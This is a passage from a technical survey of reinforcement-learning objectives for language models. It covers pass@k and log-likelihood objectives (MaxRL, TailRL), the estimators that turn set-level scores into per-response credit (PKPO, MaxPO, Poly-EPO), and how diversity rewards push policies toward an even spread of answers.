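In groups of four, the share of yes answers in the sample can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Because 0% is the closest to 10%, only a policy that never says yes always produces the highest-scoring group, so the 10% minority is lost. In general, for groups of size G, this reward removes any minority of 1/(2G) or less. Total variation distance, computed from the same frequencies, removes the 10% minority for the same reason.

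If the survey's user will draw exactly four independent answers and wants the share of yes answers among them to be as close to 10% as possible, the best policy is never to say yes. But a user who draws a thousand answers from this policy will get none from the minority who would say yes.

The bias comes from comparing rollouts with themselves. The squared share (K/G)² is an average over all G² pairs of rollouts, counting 1 for a pair when both say yes. For two different rollouts, this happens with probability p². A rollout paired with itself counts whenever it says yes, which has probability p. Leaving out the G self-pairs gives

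K(K − 1) / (G(G − 1))

whose expected value is exactly p². The corrected reward for the group is then

−[K(K − 1)/(G(G − 1)) − 2qK/G + q²]

and its expected value is −(p − q)², with the best policy at p = q for every group size from two upwards. Ferguson derives the familiar unbiased sample variance, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, from pairs of different observations in the same way.

With a 10% target and groups of four, the corrected reward is −0.01 for a group with no yes, +0.04 for a group with one and −0.08 for a group with two. The positive value corresponds to a negative squared distance, though a real squared distance can't be negative. By the uniqueness result, this is the only score for groups of four that ignores order and has the right expected value for every policy, so no other formula with these properties would avoid the positive value. Rounding it to zero would bring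 the bias back.

In the squared error, a yes paired with itself always counts as an agreement, which adds something that isn't in the objective. The reward of Arabi and colleagues avoids this by comparing each rollout only with the others in its group. Self-comparisons don't cause this problem in GRPO's mean subtraction, because the difference between a rollout's reward and itself is zero.

The plug-in score distorts the target in the same way when there are more than two answers. It multiplies the difference between each answer's target probability and an equal share by G/(G − 1), as long as no probability reaches zero. Only a uniform target is unchanged, so a developer who tests the score on evenly split questions will not notice the bias.

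### What pass@k rewards

Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k, and a group of k rollouts expresses it exactly with a score of 1 if any of them is correct. A larger group can average over all its subsets of k. If one of eight rollouts is correct, half of the possible sets of four contain it, so the unbiased estimate of pass@4 is 0.5. There are several ways of giving each rollout its share of this score, and they all serve the same objective, whose gradient is

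∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

For each prompt, the pass@k gradient has the same direction as the expected-reward gradient and differs only in weight. For k = 8, a prompt with a 1% success rate has a weight of about 7.5, one with 10% has 3.8 and one with 50% has 0.06. Pass@8 gives less weight than expected reward does to prompts that the model solves more than about 26% of the time. For k = 64, the threshold is about 6%, and a prompt with a 10% success rate has a weight of only 0.08. A developer who trains for a large k therefore almost stops improving the single-attempt success rate on problems that the model solves 10% of the time.

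Because of this shift toward hard prompts, two policies with the same expected reward can score differently. Suppose one model always solves half the prompts and never solves the others, while a second solves every prompt half the time. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but the first has a pass@8 of 50% and the second has a pass@8 of 99.6%.

On a single prompt, though, pass@k depends only on the total probability of success, as GRPO's objective does, so it doesn't reward variety among correct answers. A model that always writes the same correct proof and a model that chooses among twenty correct proofs both have a pass@k of 1. Scoring the group by its number of distinct correct proofs would reward variety, and the expected score is also a polynomial.

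The indifference depends on the prompt having a fixed set of correct answers. Suppose instead that a developer draws one survey respondent per group and scores the group 1 if at least one rollout matches that person. With two rollouts and a population split 60/40, the expected score is

0.6[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.4(1 − p²) = 0.76 − (p − 0.6)²

which is highest at exactly 60% yes. Drawing a respondent for each rollout separately rewards always saying yes, but sharing one respondent between two rollouts trains the right split. This works only for pairs and for two possible answers. With eight rollouts per respondent, the best policy says yes 51% of the time, because both answers are almost certain to appear in the group anyway.

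### MaxRL and the logarithm of the success rate

Choosing a k means deciding in advance how hard the prompts should be. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by training on a mixture of pass@k for many values of k. They start from supervised learning, where developers usually maximise the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, that probability is the success rate p. Its logarithm has the expansion

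log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail, the gradient is

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Expected reward keeps only the first term of the series for log p, where p is the success rate on a prompt. The full series weights each prompt by 1/p, so a prompt with a 1% success rate counts 50 times as much as one with a 50% rate. No group of fixed size can express the whole series, because log p is not a polynomial. MaxRL, the method of Tajwar and colleagues, truncates the series at the group size.

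The algorithm is simple. For each prompt it averages ∇ log π over the correct rollouts only, dividing by the number of correct rollouts instead of the group size. A group with no correct rollout contributes nothing. Among groups with at least one success, the average has an expected value of ∇ log p. Such groups occur with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, so the expected step is

[(1 − (1 − p)^G) / p] ∇p

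which is exactly the gradient of the first G terms. At a success rate of 10%, the weight is 5.7 with eight samples, against 10 in the limit.

| Success rate | Expected reward | Pass@8 | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, 8 samples | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | below 0.001 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

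With eight samples, MaxRL's objective is close to the logarithm of the success rate for prompts that the model solves at least half the time. On the hardest prompts, it resembles pass@8 because eight samples can't give a prompt a weight above eight. Changing the group size therefore changes the objective. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts contributes to its loss of pass@k on datasets with many easy questions, but they leave testing this to future work.

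In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If three of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 0.625/0.375, or about 1.67, and each wrong one gets −1. MaxRL also skips groups with no correct rollouts. Combined with subtracting the mean, this removes the last term of the series, so eight rollouts give seven terms and a weight of 5.2 at a 10% success rate.

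Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on a task where they could compute the exact objective. They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for the right label. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training on the labels. Training on expected reward hardly improved the classifier, because it started with a very low success rate.

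A second experiment trained a small model with about 3 million parameters on a million different 17 × 17 mazes, so the model never saw a maze twice. In tests on 256 new mazes after 9,000 training steps, MaxRL with four rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128, at every number of attempts measured.

They then trained a language model with 360 million parameters for up to 50 passes through the same school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first and reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after around 30 passes and kept improving. Pass@k fell sharply under RLOO and GRPO, but under MaxRL it stayed above the original model's level for much of the training.

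The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt, for 1,000 steps. On four mathematics tests, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. Its pass@k beat both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same success rate.

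These gains do not show that MaxRL finds more kinds of correct solution to each problem, because log p and pass@k both depend only on the total success rate. The gains may instead come from how success rates are distributed across prompts. In the team's measurements, GRPO and RLOO pushed the success rates of individual prompts toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out and found at least one correct rollout for more of the training prompts.

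The logarithm does favour a mixture when the correct answer varies. Suppose 60% of respondents say yes and one respondent is drawn per group. The full series then gives an average reward of 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), where p is the policy's probability of saying yes, and the best policy says yes exactly 60% of the time. With any number of possible answers, the best policy still matches the respondents' proportions. Cutting the series off at eight terms moves the optimum only to 60.4%, but the best policy then never gives an answer held by just 10% of respondents. Near zero probability, that answer's weight is at most eight, so it counts for 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 on average, less than the majority answer's 0.9.

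### Other weights and graded rewards

The weight does not have to approach 1/p. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, considers every method that sums ∇ log π over the correct rollouts and multiplies the sum by a number that depends only on how many were correct. Their expected weight is a polynomial in p of degree at most G − 1. This follows the earlier polynomial result, but the degree is one lower because the weight is the derivative of the objective with respect to p.

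Zheng defines a family of objectives whose weights approach 1/p^γ in large groups. Expected reward has γ = 0 and the logarithm has γ = 1, and a higher γ gives hard prompts more weight. Each objective has a cut-off version that can be estimated exactly. Under MaxRL, a group with one success and a group with five have the same influence on average, because each contributes the mean over its successes. Above γ = 1, the group with one success has more influence, although its single correct rollout is the noisiest evidence.

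Zheng argues that, because of this noise, the logarithm is not inherently the best objective. The right γ depends on the measure the developer cares about, how easily training can improve performance on each prompt, and the variance of the updates. Zheng also warns that raising γ makes the steps larger, so in a comparison at one learning rate, an objective can appear better only because its steps are larger. The argument is mathematical, illustrated with stylised curves, and does not establish which γ works best for a real model.

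MaxRL needs right-or-wrong rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with MaxRL's, extends it to graded rewards between 0 and 1. The method maximises the logarithm of the probability that a response's reward exceeds a threshold, averaged over all possible thresholds. As in MaxRL, the gradient is a series, and a group of G rollouts gives its first G terms, but the expected best reward among k responses replaces pass@k.

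Their method, TailRL, computes it by dividing the credit for each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed that threshold. For example, if three rollouts have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all three share the first 0.2, the better two share the next 0.3, and the best one gets the last 0.4. Their weights before centring are about 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62, so the best rollout gets about nine times the weight of the worst, although its reward is only 4.5 times as high.

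TailRL helped more when good responses were rarer at the start. In mazes where the starting policy found a shortest path between 0.01% and 1% of the time, TailRL could learn reliably from the weakest starting policies, but GRPO and RLOO could not. The differences narrowed when the starting policy succeeded more often. On a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt. TailRL matched RLOO's accuracy at 1,024 attempts with eight attempts for a 3-billion-parameter model and four for a 7-billion-parameter model.

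In one task, the model rewrote programs to make them faster. A wrong rewrite earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed-up, so copying the original program earned a safe reward of 1. At the start, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. Over 98% of their programs were correct, and their average reward was just below 1. TailRL produced more wrong programs, but its average reward reached 2.92, and on average the best of its 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the original.

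TailRL's average reward of 2.92 is higher than 1, so it also beat GRPO and RLOO on expected reward, the measure they are designed to maximise. Those two methods got stuck on copying, which was not the best policy for expected reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues present the result as a failure of expected reward, but at least in this experiment, the changed objective helped mainly by preserving rare good responses long enough for training to reinforce them.

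## How is a score for the set turned into credit for each response?

A developer can find out how much one response contributes to a set by comparing the scores of sets that contain it with the scores of sets that do not. This takes more rollouts than the set has members, so a score on pairs needs at least three rollouts. Researchers have published several ways of making this comparison for pass@k. Most produce the same update on average, but they differ in how noisy the update is and how they treat wrong answers.

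### Why a shared score gives no signal

If a developer gives every rollout in a group of four the group's pass@4 score, GRPO cancels that score when it subtracts the group mean. The same happens to any score that the whole group shares.

The developer could skip the subtraction. The gradient of the expected score f of a set of n responses is

∇E[f] = E[f(y₁, …, yₙ) · (∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + ∇ log π(yₙ | x))]

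so weighting every rollout by the raw score gives the right step on average. But a group with one correct answer and three wrong ones then pushes all four up equally. The correct answer gains only over many groups, because every group that contains it scores 1, while some groups that contain a wrong answer score 0.

A less noisy solution is to sample several groups for the same prompt and compare their scores. Chen and colleagues (2025) started from this idea when they adapted GRPO to pass@k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe their method as splitting the rollouts into separate groups of k. This requires many samples, since comparing eight groups of four takes 32 rollouts.

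Giving every response its set's score also makes credit depend on which responses are grouped together by chance. If four rollouts, one of them correct, are split into two pairs scored by pass@2, the pair with the correct rollout scores 1, the other scores 0, and the mean is 1/2. Both members of the first pair get an advantage of +1/2, even though one of them is wrong and was paired with the correct rollout by chance.

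### Averaging over overlapping subsets

Four rollouts make only two separate pairs, but they make six pairs if the pairs may overlap. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, use this to turn any set score that ignores order into advantages for single responses. They call the general approach set reinforcement learning, a name that Hamid and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper on polychromic objectives. For each prompt, the algorithm goes through these steps:

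1. Sample N rollouts.
2. Form subsets of n rollouts, with n smaller than N. These can be all the possible subsets or a random selection.
3. Score each subset and subtract the mean score of all the subsets.
4. Give each rollout the average of these results over the subsets that contain it.

Step 4 gives the rollout's marginal set advantage, which GRPO or a similar algorithm can use in place of its usual advantage.

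In the example with one correct rollout out of four, three of the six pairs contain the correct rollout and score 1, so the mean is 1/2. The correct rollout appears only in pairs that score 1, so its advantage is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A wrong rollout appears in one pair that scores 1 and two that score 0, so its advantage is (1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2)/3 = −1/6.

With two correct rollouts, five of the six pairs score 1, and the mean is 5/6. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1/6, and each wrong one gets (1/6 + 1/6 − 5/6)/3 = −1/6. With three correct rollouts, every pair contains at least one of them, so all the advantages are zero. Subtracting the mean of the individual rewards would instead give each correct rollout 0.25 and the wrong one −0.75.

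There are three ways to split four rollouts into two separate pairs. Averaging the advantages over all three gives the same values of 1/2 and −1/6. Overlapping subsets therefore remove the randomness of choosing one split, without requiring more rollouts.

Orney and colleagues prove that the average step is the gradient of the expected set score, multiplied by a positive constant. When the algorithm uses every subset, the estimate is a U-statistic, and the constant is (N − n)/n. In their note *Set Reinforcement Learning*, Hamid and colleagues give the equivalent constant for a version that sums the subset advantages instead of averaging them. Both constants are zero when N = n, where there is only one group with one shared score.

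For pairs from four rollouts, the constant is 1, so the result is easy to check. If p is the success rate, groups with one correct rollout contribute 2(1 − p)² to the expected step and groups with two contribute 2p(1 − p). Together they make

[2(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)] ∇p = 2(1 − p) ∇p

which is exactly the gradient of pass@2.

### A reward that changes with the policy

Every response in a set has an implied reward, which is the expected score of a set that contains it when the policy supplies the other members:

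R_π(y) = E[f(y, y₂, …, yₙ)]

Under pass@2, a correct answer has an implied reward of 1, and a wrong answer has an implied reward of p, the probability that the other answer in the pair is correct. The gap between them is 0.9 when the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.1 when it succeeds 90% of the time.

For pass@k on a single prompt, this dependence only changes the size of the update, but for other scores it can reverse the direction. Suppose a pair of answers to the car question scores 1 if the answers differ. If p is the probability of yes, the implied reward is 1 − p for "yes" and p for "no". A policy that says yes 80% of the time gets 0.2 for yes and 0.8 for no, so training lowers the share of yes. At 30% yes, training raises it, so no fixed pair of rewards could have the same effect as this score.

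One can always write down an implied reward, but it describes only the current policy and changes with the next update. Orney and colleagues therefore do not count set reinforcement learning as ordinary reinforcement learning with a better reward. Reusing old rollouts for several updates is also riskier than usual, because the implied rewards go out of date along with the samples. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) analyzes only the case of fresh rollouts for each update and leaves reuse to future work.

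The implied reward also explains Arabi and colleagues' method for matching a target distribution. For the squared distance from the target, the implied reward of an answer in a pair is its target probability minus its current probability, plus a constant. Their reward is an estimate of twice this difference, because a pair has two responses.

In their note, Hamid and colleagues criticise a method by Li and colleagues (2025) that multiplies a response's own reward by its diversity and treats the other responses as constants. This does no harm if the score treats all members of the set alike, because each member then contributes the same expected amount to the gradient, and crediting only one of them just divides the step by n. But this product does not treat the members alike, because a wrong response gets nothing even if it is what makes the set diverse. If the whole set shares the score,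 the wrong response can get credit for that diversity.

The score determines whether a wrong answer can gain from its set. Under pass@k, the expected advantage of a wrong answer is −p(1 − p)^(k−1), which is never positive. When the score is the reward of the set's majority answer, the expected advantage can be positive if there are several wrong answers, although Hamid and colleagues state that it cannot. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40%, a popular wrong answer has nearly 60%, and another wrong answer is very rare. With five votes and ties broken at random, the correct answer wins about 32% of the time. If one of the five votes goes to the rare answer, the correct answer wins about 35% of the time, because that vote would more often have gone to the popular wrong answer than to the correct one. Training would therefore make the rare wrong answer more likely.

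### Several estimators of one gradient

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (PKPO; Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) optimizes pass@k differently, by giving each correct rollout a weight of k/N and each wrong one a weight of k/N times the estimated pass@(k − 1) of the other rollouts. With four rollouts and k = 2, a correct rollout gets a weight of 1/2, and a wrong one gets 1/6 if one rollout is correct or 1/3 if two are.

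These weights agree with the marginal set advantages up to a constant factor, even though they are positive for wrong answers. Adding the same amount to every response's weight has no effect on average, so only the differences matter. Subtracting the mean weight leaves 1/4 for the correct rollout and −1/12 for each wrong one when one rollout is correct, and 1/12 and −1/12 when two are. These values are half the marginal set advantages. In general the ratio is k/N, which depends only on the chosen sizes, so changing the learning rate can compensate for it. Walder and Karkhanis describe the positive weights as a way to encourage exploration, but the wrong answers' weights are still below the mean.

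Without a baseline, these weights are noisy, so in their experiments Walder and Karkhanis subtract from each subset's score the best reward among the other rollouts in the subset. A rollout then gets credit only for improving on the best of the others. If rewards are right-or-wrong, it must be the only correct rollout in the subset. Tang and colleagues (2025) had proposed this for k = N, where there is a single subset. Walder and Karkhanis extended it to smaller k by averaging over subsets.

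This credit is never negative, which Takashiro and colleagues regard as a defect. For each response, their method, MaxPO, averages the best reward in each subset that contains the response and subtracts the same average for equally large subsets that do not. The advantages in each group then sum to zero. Like PKPO, MaxPO works for graded rewards, where the goal is max@k, the expected highest reward among k responses.

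RLOO_K, the estimator of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, multiplies each rollout's ordinary leave-one-out advantage by the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail, which it estimates from the other rollouts only.

The table gives the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts for pass@2 with four rollouts. Each row is scaled so that its expected step is the gradient of pass@2.

| Estimator | One correct | Two correct | Three correct |
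|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal set advantage, MaxPO | 1/2 and −1/6 | 1/6 and −1/6 | 0 and 0 |
| PKPO, weights without a baseline | 1/2 and 1/6 | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| PKPO, improvement on the partners | 1/2 and 0 | 1/3 and 0 | 1/6 and 0 |
| RLOO_K | 1/2 and −1/9 | 2/9 and −1/9 | 1/18 and 0 |

All of these estimators are unbiased here, so the choice between them depends on noise. A rough measure is the expected sum of squared advantages, which is proportional to the noise if the log-probability gradients of different rollouts are equally large and point in unrelated directions. At a success rate of 50%, this sum is 0.67 for the weights without a baseline, 0.17 for improvement on the partners, 0.13 for MaxPO and 0.12 for RLOO_K. At 90%, it is 0.007 for MaxPO and 0.04 for improvement on the partners, but at 10% MaxPO is the noisier of the two, with 0.10 against 0.08. Advantages that sum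 to zero are therefore not always less noisy, at least in groups this small.

The obvious way to make PKPO's credits sum to zero causes a real bias. If the developer subtracts from each rollout's improvement credit the average credit of the others, the expected step becomes proportional to

(N/k − 1) ∇max@k + ∇max@(k − 1)

With eight rollouts and k = 2, this is a 3:1 mix of max@2 and ordinary expected reward. Takashiro and colleagues tested these sizes in a simulation with a fixed list of actions, where they could compute the true gradient. When they averaged over more groups, the errors of MaxPO and the plain improvement credits shrank, but the error of this third version stayed roughly constant.

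Dividing by a standard deviation changes the objective in a different way. The method of Chen and colleagues amounts to dividing the marginal set advantages by the standard deviation of the subset scores. In the example with four rollouts, a correct rollout then gets 1 if it is the only correct one and about 0.45 if there are two. The division reduces the ratio between these credits from 3 to about 2.2. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, with many rollouts, the method maximises (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k) instead of pass@k. Takashiro and colleagues class it with MaxPO because both methods step in the same direction for a single prompt. The two differ across prompts because the divisor changes with the success rate.

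### What the experiments found

Walder and Karkhanis trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with 16 rollouts per problem and three random seeds. They compared different values of k, Tang and colleagues' method with k = 16, and an entropy bonus. The table shows success rates in percent on held-out problems.

| Training | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@16 | Code, pass@1 | Code, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
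| Expected reward (k = 1) | 22.2 | 42.6 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| PKPO, k = 8 | 20.7 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
| Tang and colleagues, k = 16 | 19.5 | 44.8 | 34.4 | 66.4 |

Training for k = 8 lowered the success rate on single attempts by about two percentage points and raised it on 16 attempts by six to eleven. The method of Tang and colleagues did worse than PKPO even on pass@16, its own objective. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to the method's variance, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. With 16 rollouts and k = 16, a rollout gets credit only if it is the only correct one. At a success rate of 30%, this happens in about 2% of groups, whereas with k = 8 some rollout gets credit in about 99% of groups. However, Walder and Karkhanis developed PKPO, and their comparison changes the objective as well as the estimator.

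The loss on single attempts is avoidable. In one run, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps, then switched to k = 1. The final model was as good on single attempts as one trained with k = 1 throughout, and better on several attempts.

On hard problems, training for pass@k also improved single attempts. Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 on the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the model must infer a rule from a few coloured grids. When trained for expected reward, the model solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during training, and 2% of held-out puzzles in a single attempt. When trained for pass@8, it solved 84% and 27%. As in the program-rewriting task of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, training for expected reward got stuck far below the expected reward the model could reach.

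Takashiro and colleagues compared MaxPO with PKPO at the same k of 2, which better isolates the effect of the baseline. On average over five mathematics tests, MaxPO improved pass@256 by 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GRPO was still competitive with very few attempts. They also estimated the variance of the updates from the optimiser's running averages. By the end of training, this estimate was 77.4% lower for MaxPO than for PKPO on the Llama model. The better baseline may not account for the whole difference, because the estimate includes variation between prompts and the two policies had diverged by then.

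### Does leave-one-out credit break the shared signal?

Hamid and colleagues at Stanford, who developed set reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 paper that it must compare whole sets and give every response in a set the same signal. They contrast this with the leave-one-out method of Tang and colleagues, which credits each response with the difference between the set's score with and without it. Orney and colleagues say that leave-one-out estimators break this shared credit, and *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) calls them "strictly precluded".

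The algebra does not support the objection. For rollout i, let u_i be the average score of the subsets that contain it and v_i the average score of those that do not. A fraction n/N of all subsets contain the rollout, so the mean score of all subsets is (n/N)u_i + (1 − n/N)v_i. The marginal set advantage is u_i minus this mean:

u_i − mean = (1 − n/N)(u_i − v_i)

The difference u_i − v_i is leave-one-out credit, and it equals MaxPO's advantage when the score is based on the highest reward. In the example with one correct rollout out of four, a wrong rollout has u = 1/3 and v = 2/3, so half the difference is −1/6. The identity holds for every set score, as long as the algorithm uses all subsets. The two kinds of credit then differ only by a constant factor, which the learning rate absorbs.

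Orney and colleagues base the ban on the rule that a set's baseline must not depend on any of its members. Their own baseline breaks this rule because it averages over all the subsets, including the set itself and many that overlap with it. The violation is harmless because it only shrinks the step.

The members of a subset share one advantage in step 3 of the algorithm but not after step 4, and GRPO uses only the values from step 4. In the example, the correct rollout gets 1/2 and each wrong one gets −1/6, although the two members of each pair shared a value in step 3. Each response's credit still depends on the other responses, as it does with leave-one-out credit.

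The objection is stronger against the form that Tang and colleagues use, because it compares a set of n with a set of n − 1. The average step is still correct, since the score of the smaller set does not depend on the removed response. But in a single group, the credit can mislead if the score changes with the size of the set. Suppose the score is the average reward multiplied by the number of distinct strategies per response. A correct response alone scores 1. Adding a wrong response that uses a different strategy lowers the score to 1/2, so the wrong response gets −1/2. But a pair of correct responses with the same strategy also scores 1/2, so the mixed pair is no worse than that pair. Comparing sets of equal size, as u_i − v_i does, avoids the problem.

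### The cost of scoring many subsets

The number of subsets grows quickly. Eight rollouts have 70 subsets of four, 16 have 12,870 subsets of eight, and 32 have about 10.5 million subsets of eight.

For pass@k and max@k, the algorithm doesn't need to list the subsets. Walder and Karkhanis sort the rollouts by reward and use a formula to count the subsets in which each rollout is the best. This takes time proportional to k + N log N, which is negligible compared with generating the responses. MaxPO's baseline takes time proportional to N², which is still small for groups of this size.

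Other scores take little compute if the most demanding step runs only once per prompt. Orney and colleagues ask a language model to sort all the rollouts for a prompt by strategy in a single step, so that scoring each subset only requires counting its strategies. Their mathematics experiments have eight rollouts per prompt, few enough that they can use every subset.

In *SPIRAL*, Hamid and colleagues train a model to write several attempts at a problem, then read n of them and write a final answer. The score for each subset of n attempts is the average reward of several final answers based on it. Scoring a subset requires generating new responses, which takes a lot of computation, so they score only a random selection of subsets. On mathematics problems, with the same training computation, they report up to 15% better performance than GRPO when the models combine several attempts. GRPO trains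 for a different goal, so this result is evidence for the design as a whole rather than for the credit rule in particular.

Selecting subsets at random keeps the expected step proportional to the true gradient, but it brings back some of the noise of separate groups. With eight attempts and ten scored subsets of four, each attempt appears in five scored subsets on average, out of the 35 possible subsets that contain it. A useless attempt can then get a positive advantage because strong attempts happened to be in the same subsets. Scoring more subsets reduces this noise but requires more final answers, and the developer could use the same computation for more attempts or more prompts.

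## What do diversity rewards make more diverse?

A diversity reward spreads a policy over whatever its measure counts as different, which may be meanings, strategies or just wording. If the answers are equally good, all the designs in this section score highest when the policy gives every answer equally often. An even spread helps with brainstorming or finding new proofs, but it does not reflect how common each view is in a population. If a policy starts by giving views at the rates people hold them, a view held by 2% of people earns more reward than one held by 60%, until the policy gives both equally often.

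### Five measures of variety

The method that Hamid and colleagues criticised for multiplying a response's reward by its diversity is Darling (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. It relies on a classifier, a model that learns from human judgments whether two responses mean the same. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses in its group that differ from it, and its reward is

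r_i = quality_i × diversity_i

In one example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes each differ from all the rest, so their diversity is 1. If every joke has a quality of 0.9, the rewards are 0.6 for the bug jokes and 0.9 for the others. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation.

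As Arabi and colleagues describe GAPO (Anschel and colleagues, 2025), a rollout's reward is 1 minus the difference between its answer's share of the group and the share each valid option would have if all were equally common. If there are four valid options and eight rollouts give A five times, B twice and C once, the rewards are 0.625 for A, 1 for B and 1.125 for C. The equal share of 1/4 appears in every reward, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, leaving a penalty on common answers.

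A third method, SetPO, allows for degrees of similarity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and use the embeddings to give each pair of responses a similarity between 0 and 1. If m_i is a response's average similarity to the others, the diversity of the group is

D = average of −log(1 + m_i)

The algorithm computes D with and without each response, and the difference s_i is that response's contribution to D. It adds λs_i to the ordinary GRPO advantage, where λ sets the weight of diversity. In a group of five identical responses and one unrelated response, the unrelated one contributes 0.20 and each identical one contributes −0.04.

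Poly-EPO, the method of Orney and colleagues, scores a set of n responses by

average reward × (number of distinct strategies / n)

A judge model groups the responses to each problem by their overall approach and the methods they use at key steps. It is instructed to ignore wording, arithmetic slips and the final answer. The main experiments score sets of four responses and use the subset estimator from the previous section.

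The last design comes from determinantal point processes, probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) treats each response's embedding as a vector of length one and puts the similarities of all pairs in a matrix L. The determinant of L is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two responses with similarity s, it is 1 − s², which falls to zero when they are identical. The paper's method, DQO, adds α log det(L + I) to the group's total reward, where α is a weight and I is the identity matrix. Without I, the logarithm would approach minus infinity as two responses became identical. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) applies the same mathematics to reasoning models and treats the rollouts as a cooperating team.

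DQO uses a volume because the average distance between pairs can be high even when many responses are the same. Cosine distance, a common measure for embeddings, runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Two pairs of duplicates that point in opposite directions have an average distance of 1.33, while four unrelated responses average only 1. DQO's measure gives the duplicates 1.61 and the unrelated responses 2.77. It also gives 1.61 to four identical responses, because opposite embeddings lie on one line, but text embeddings seldom point in opposite directions. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues asked trained models 100 times to recommend a city to visit. A model trained with GRPO kept recommending the same city, one trained on average distance mostly named two, and one trained with DQO named the widest range.

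### All five favour an even spread

This comparison of the designs assumes that any two answers are either the same or entirely different, and that all answers are equally good. The table shows the diversity term that each design gives a policy on average, where p is the probability of each answer and Σ is the sum over answers. The scales differ between rows, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

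| Design | Average diversity term | Four answers at 25% each | One at 97%, three at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darling, GAPO | 1 − Σp² | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| SetPO, large groups | −Σp log(1 + p) | −0.22 | −0.66 |
| Poly-EPO, sets of four | ¼ Σ[1 − (1 − p)⁴] | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| DQO, groups of four | average of Σ log(1 + number of times the answer appears) | 2.38 | 1.66 |

The Poly-EPO row gives the average fraction of the four possible strategies that appear in a set of four responses. If the strategies are equally likely, each appears with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68, so the average fraction is also 0.68. If one strategy has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the first almost always appears but each of the others appears in only 3.9% of sets, so the average fraction is about (1 + 3 × 0.039)/4, or 0.28.

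Darling and GAPO therefore lower the collision probability, which is a polynomial of degree two. Poly-EPO's count is a polynomial of degree four, and SetPO targets a logarithm, which a finite group can only approximate. In every row, an answer adds less diversity the more common it already is, so the best policy gives all answers equally often.

When the answers are opinions, this goal conflicts with representing a population's views in proportion. Suppose 60% of a population hold one view, 38% another and 2% a third. A policy that reproduces these shares scores 0.48 on distinct answers in sets of four, while one that gives each view a third of the time scores 0.60. Under the first policy, a response gets credit for adding a view only if the other three responses in its set lack it. This happens 6.4% of the time for the majority view and 94% of the time for the 2% view, so a response with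 the 2% view gets about 15 times as much credit. If the model can also invent a fourth view that nobody holds, the highest-scoring policy gives that view in a quarter of its answers.

The result also depends on how finely the measure divides the answers. If a judge distinguishes three arguments for a car ban and one against it, an even spread over arguments produces 75% support for the ban. If the judge classified answers only by conclusion, an even spread would produce 50%, and neither figure depends on the population's actual opinion.

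For fiction, where there may be no population to match, developers can choose a uniform distribution as the target. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) aims for each group to contain an equal number of stories in each genre, style and tone.

### How GRPO weakens a diversity reward

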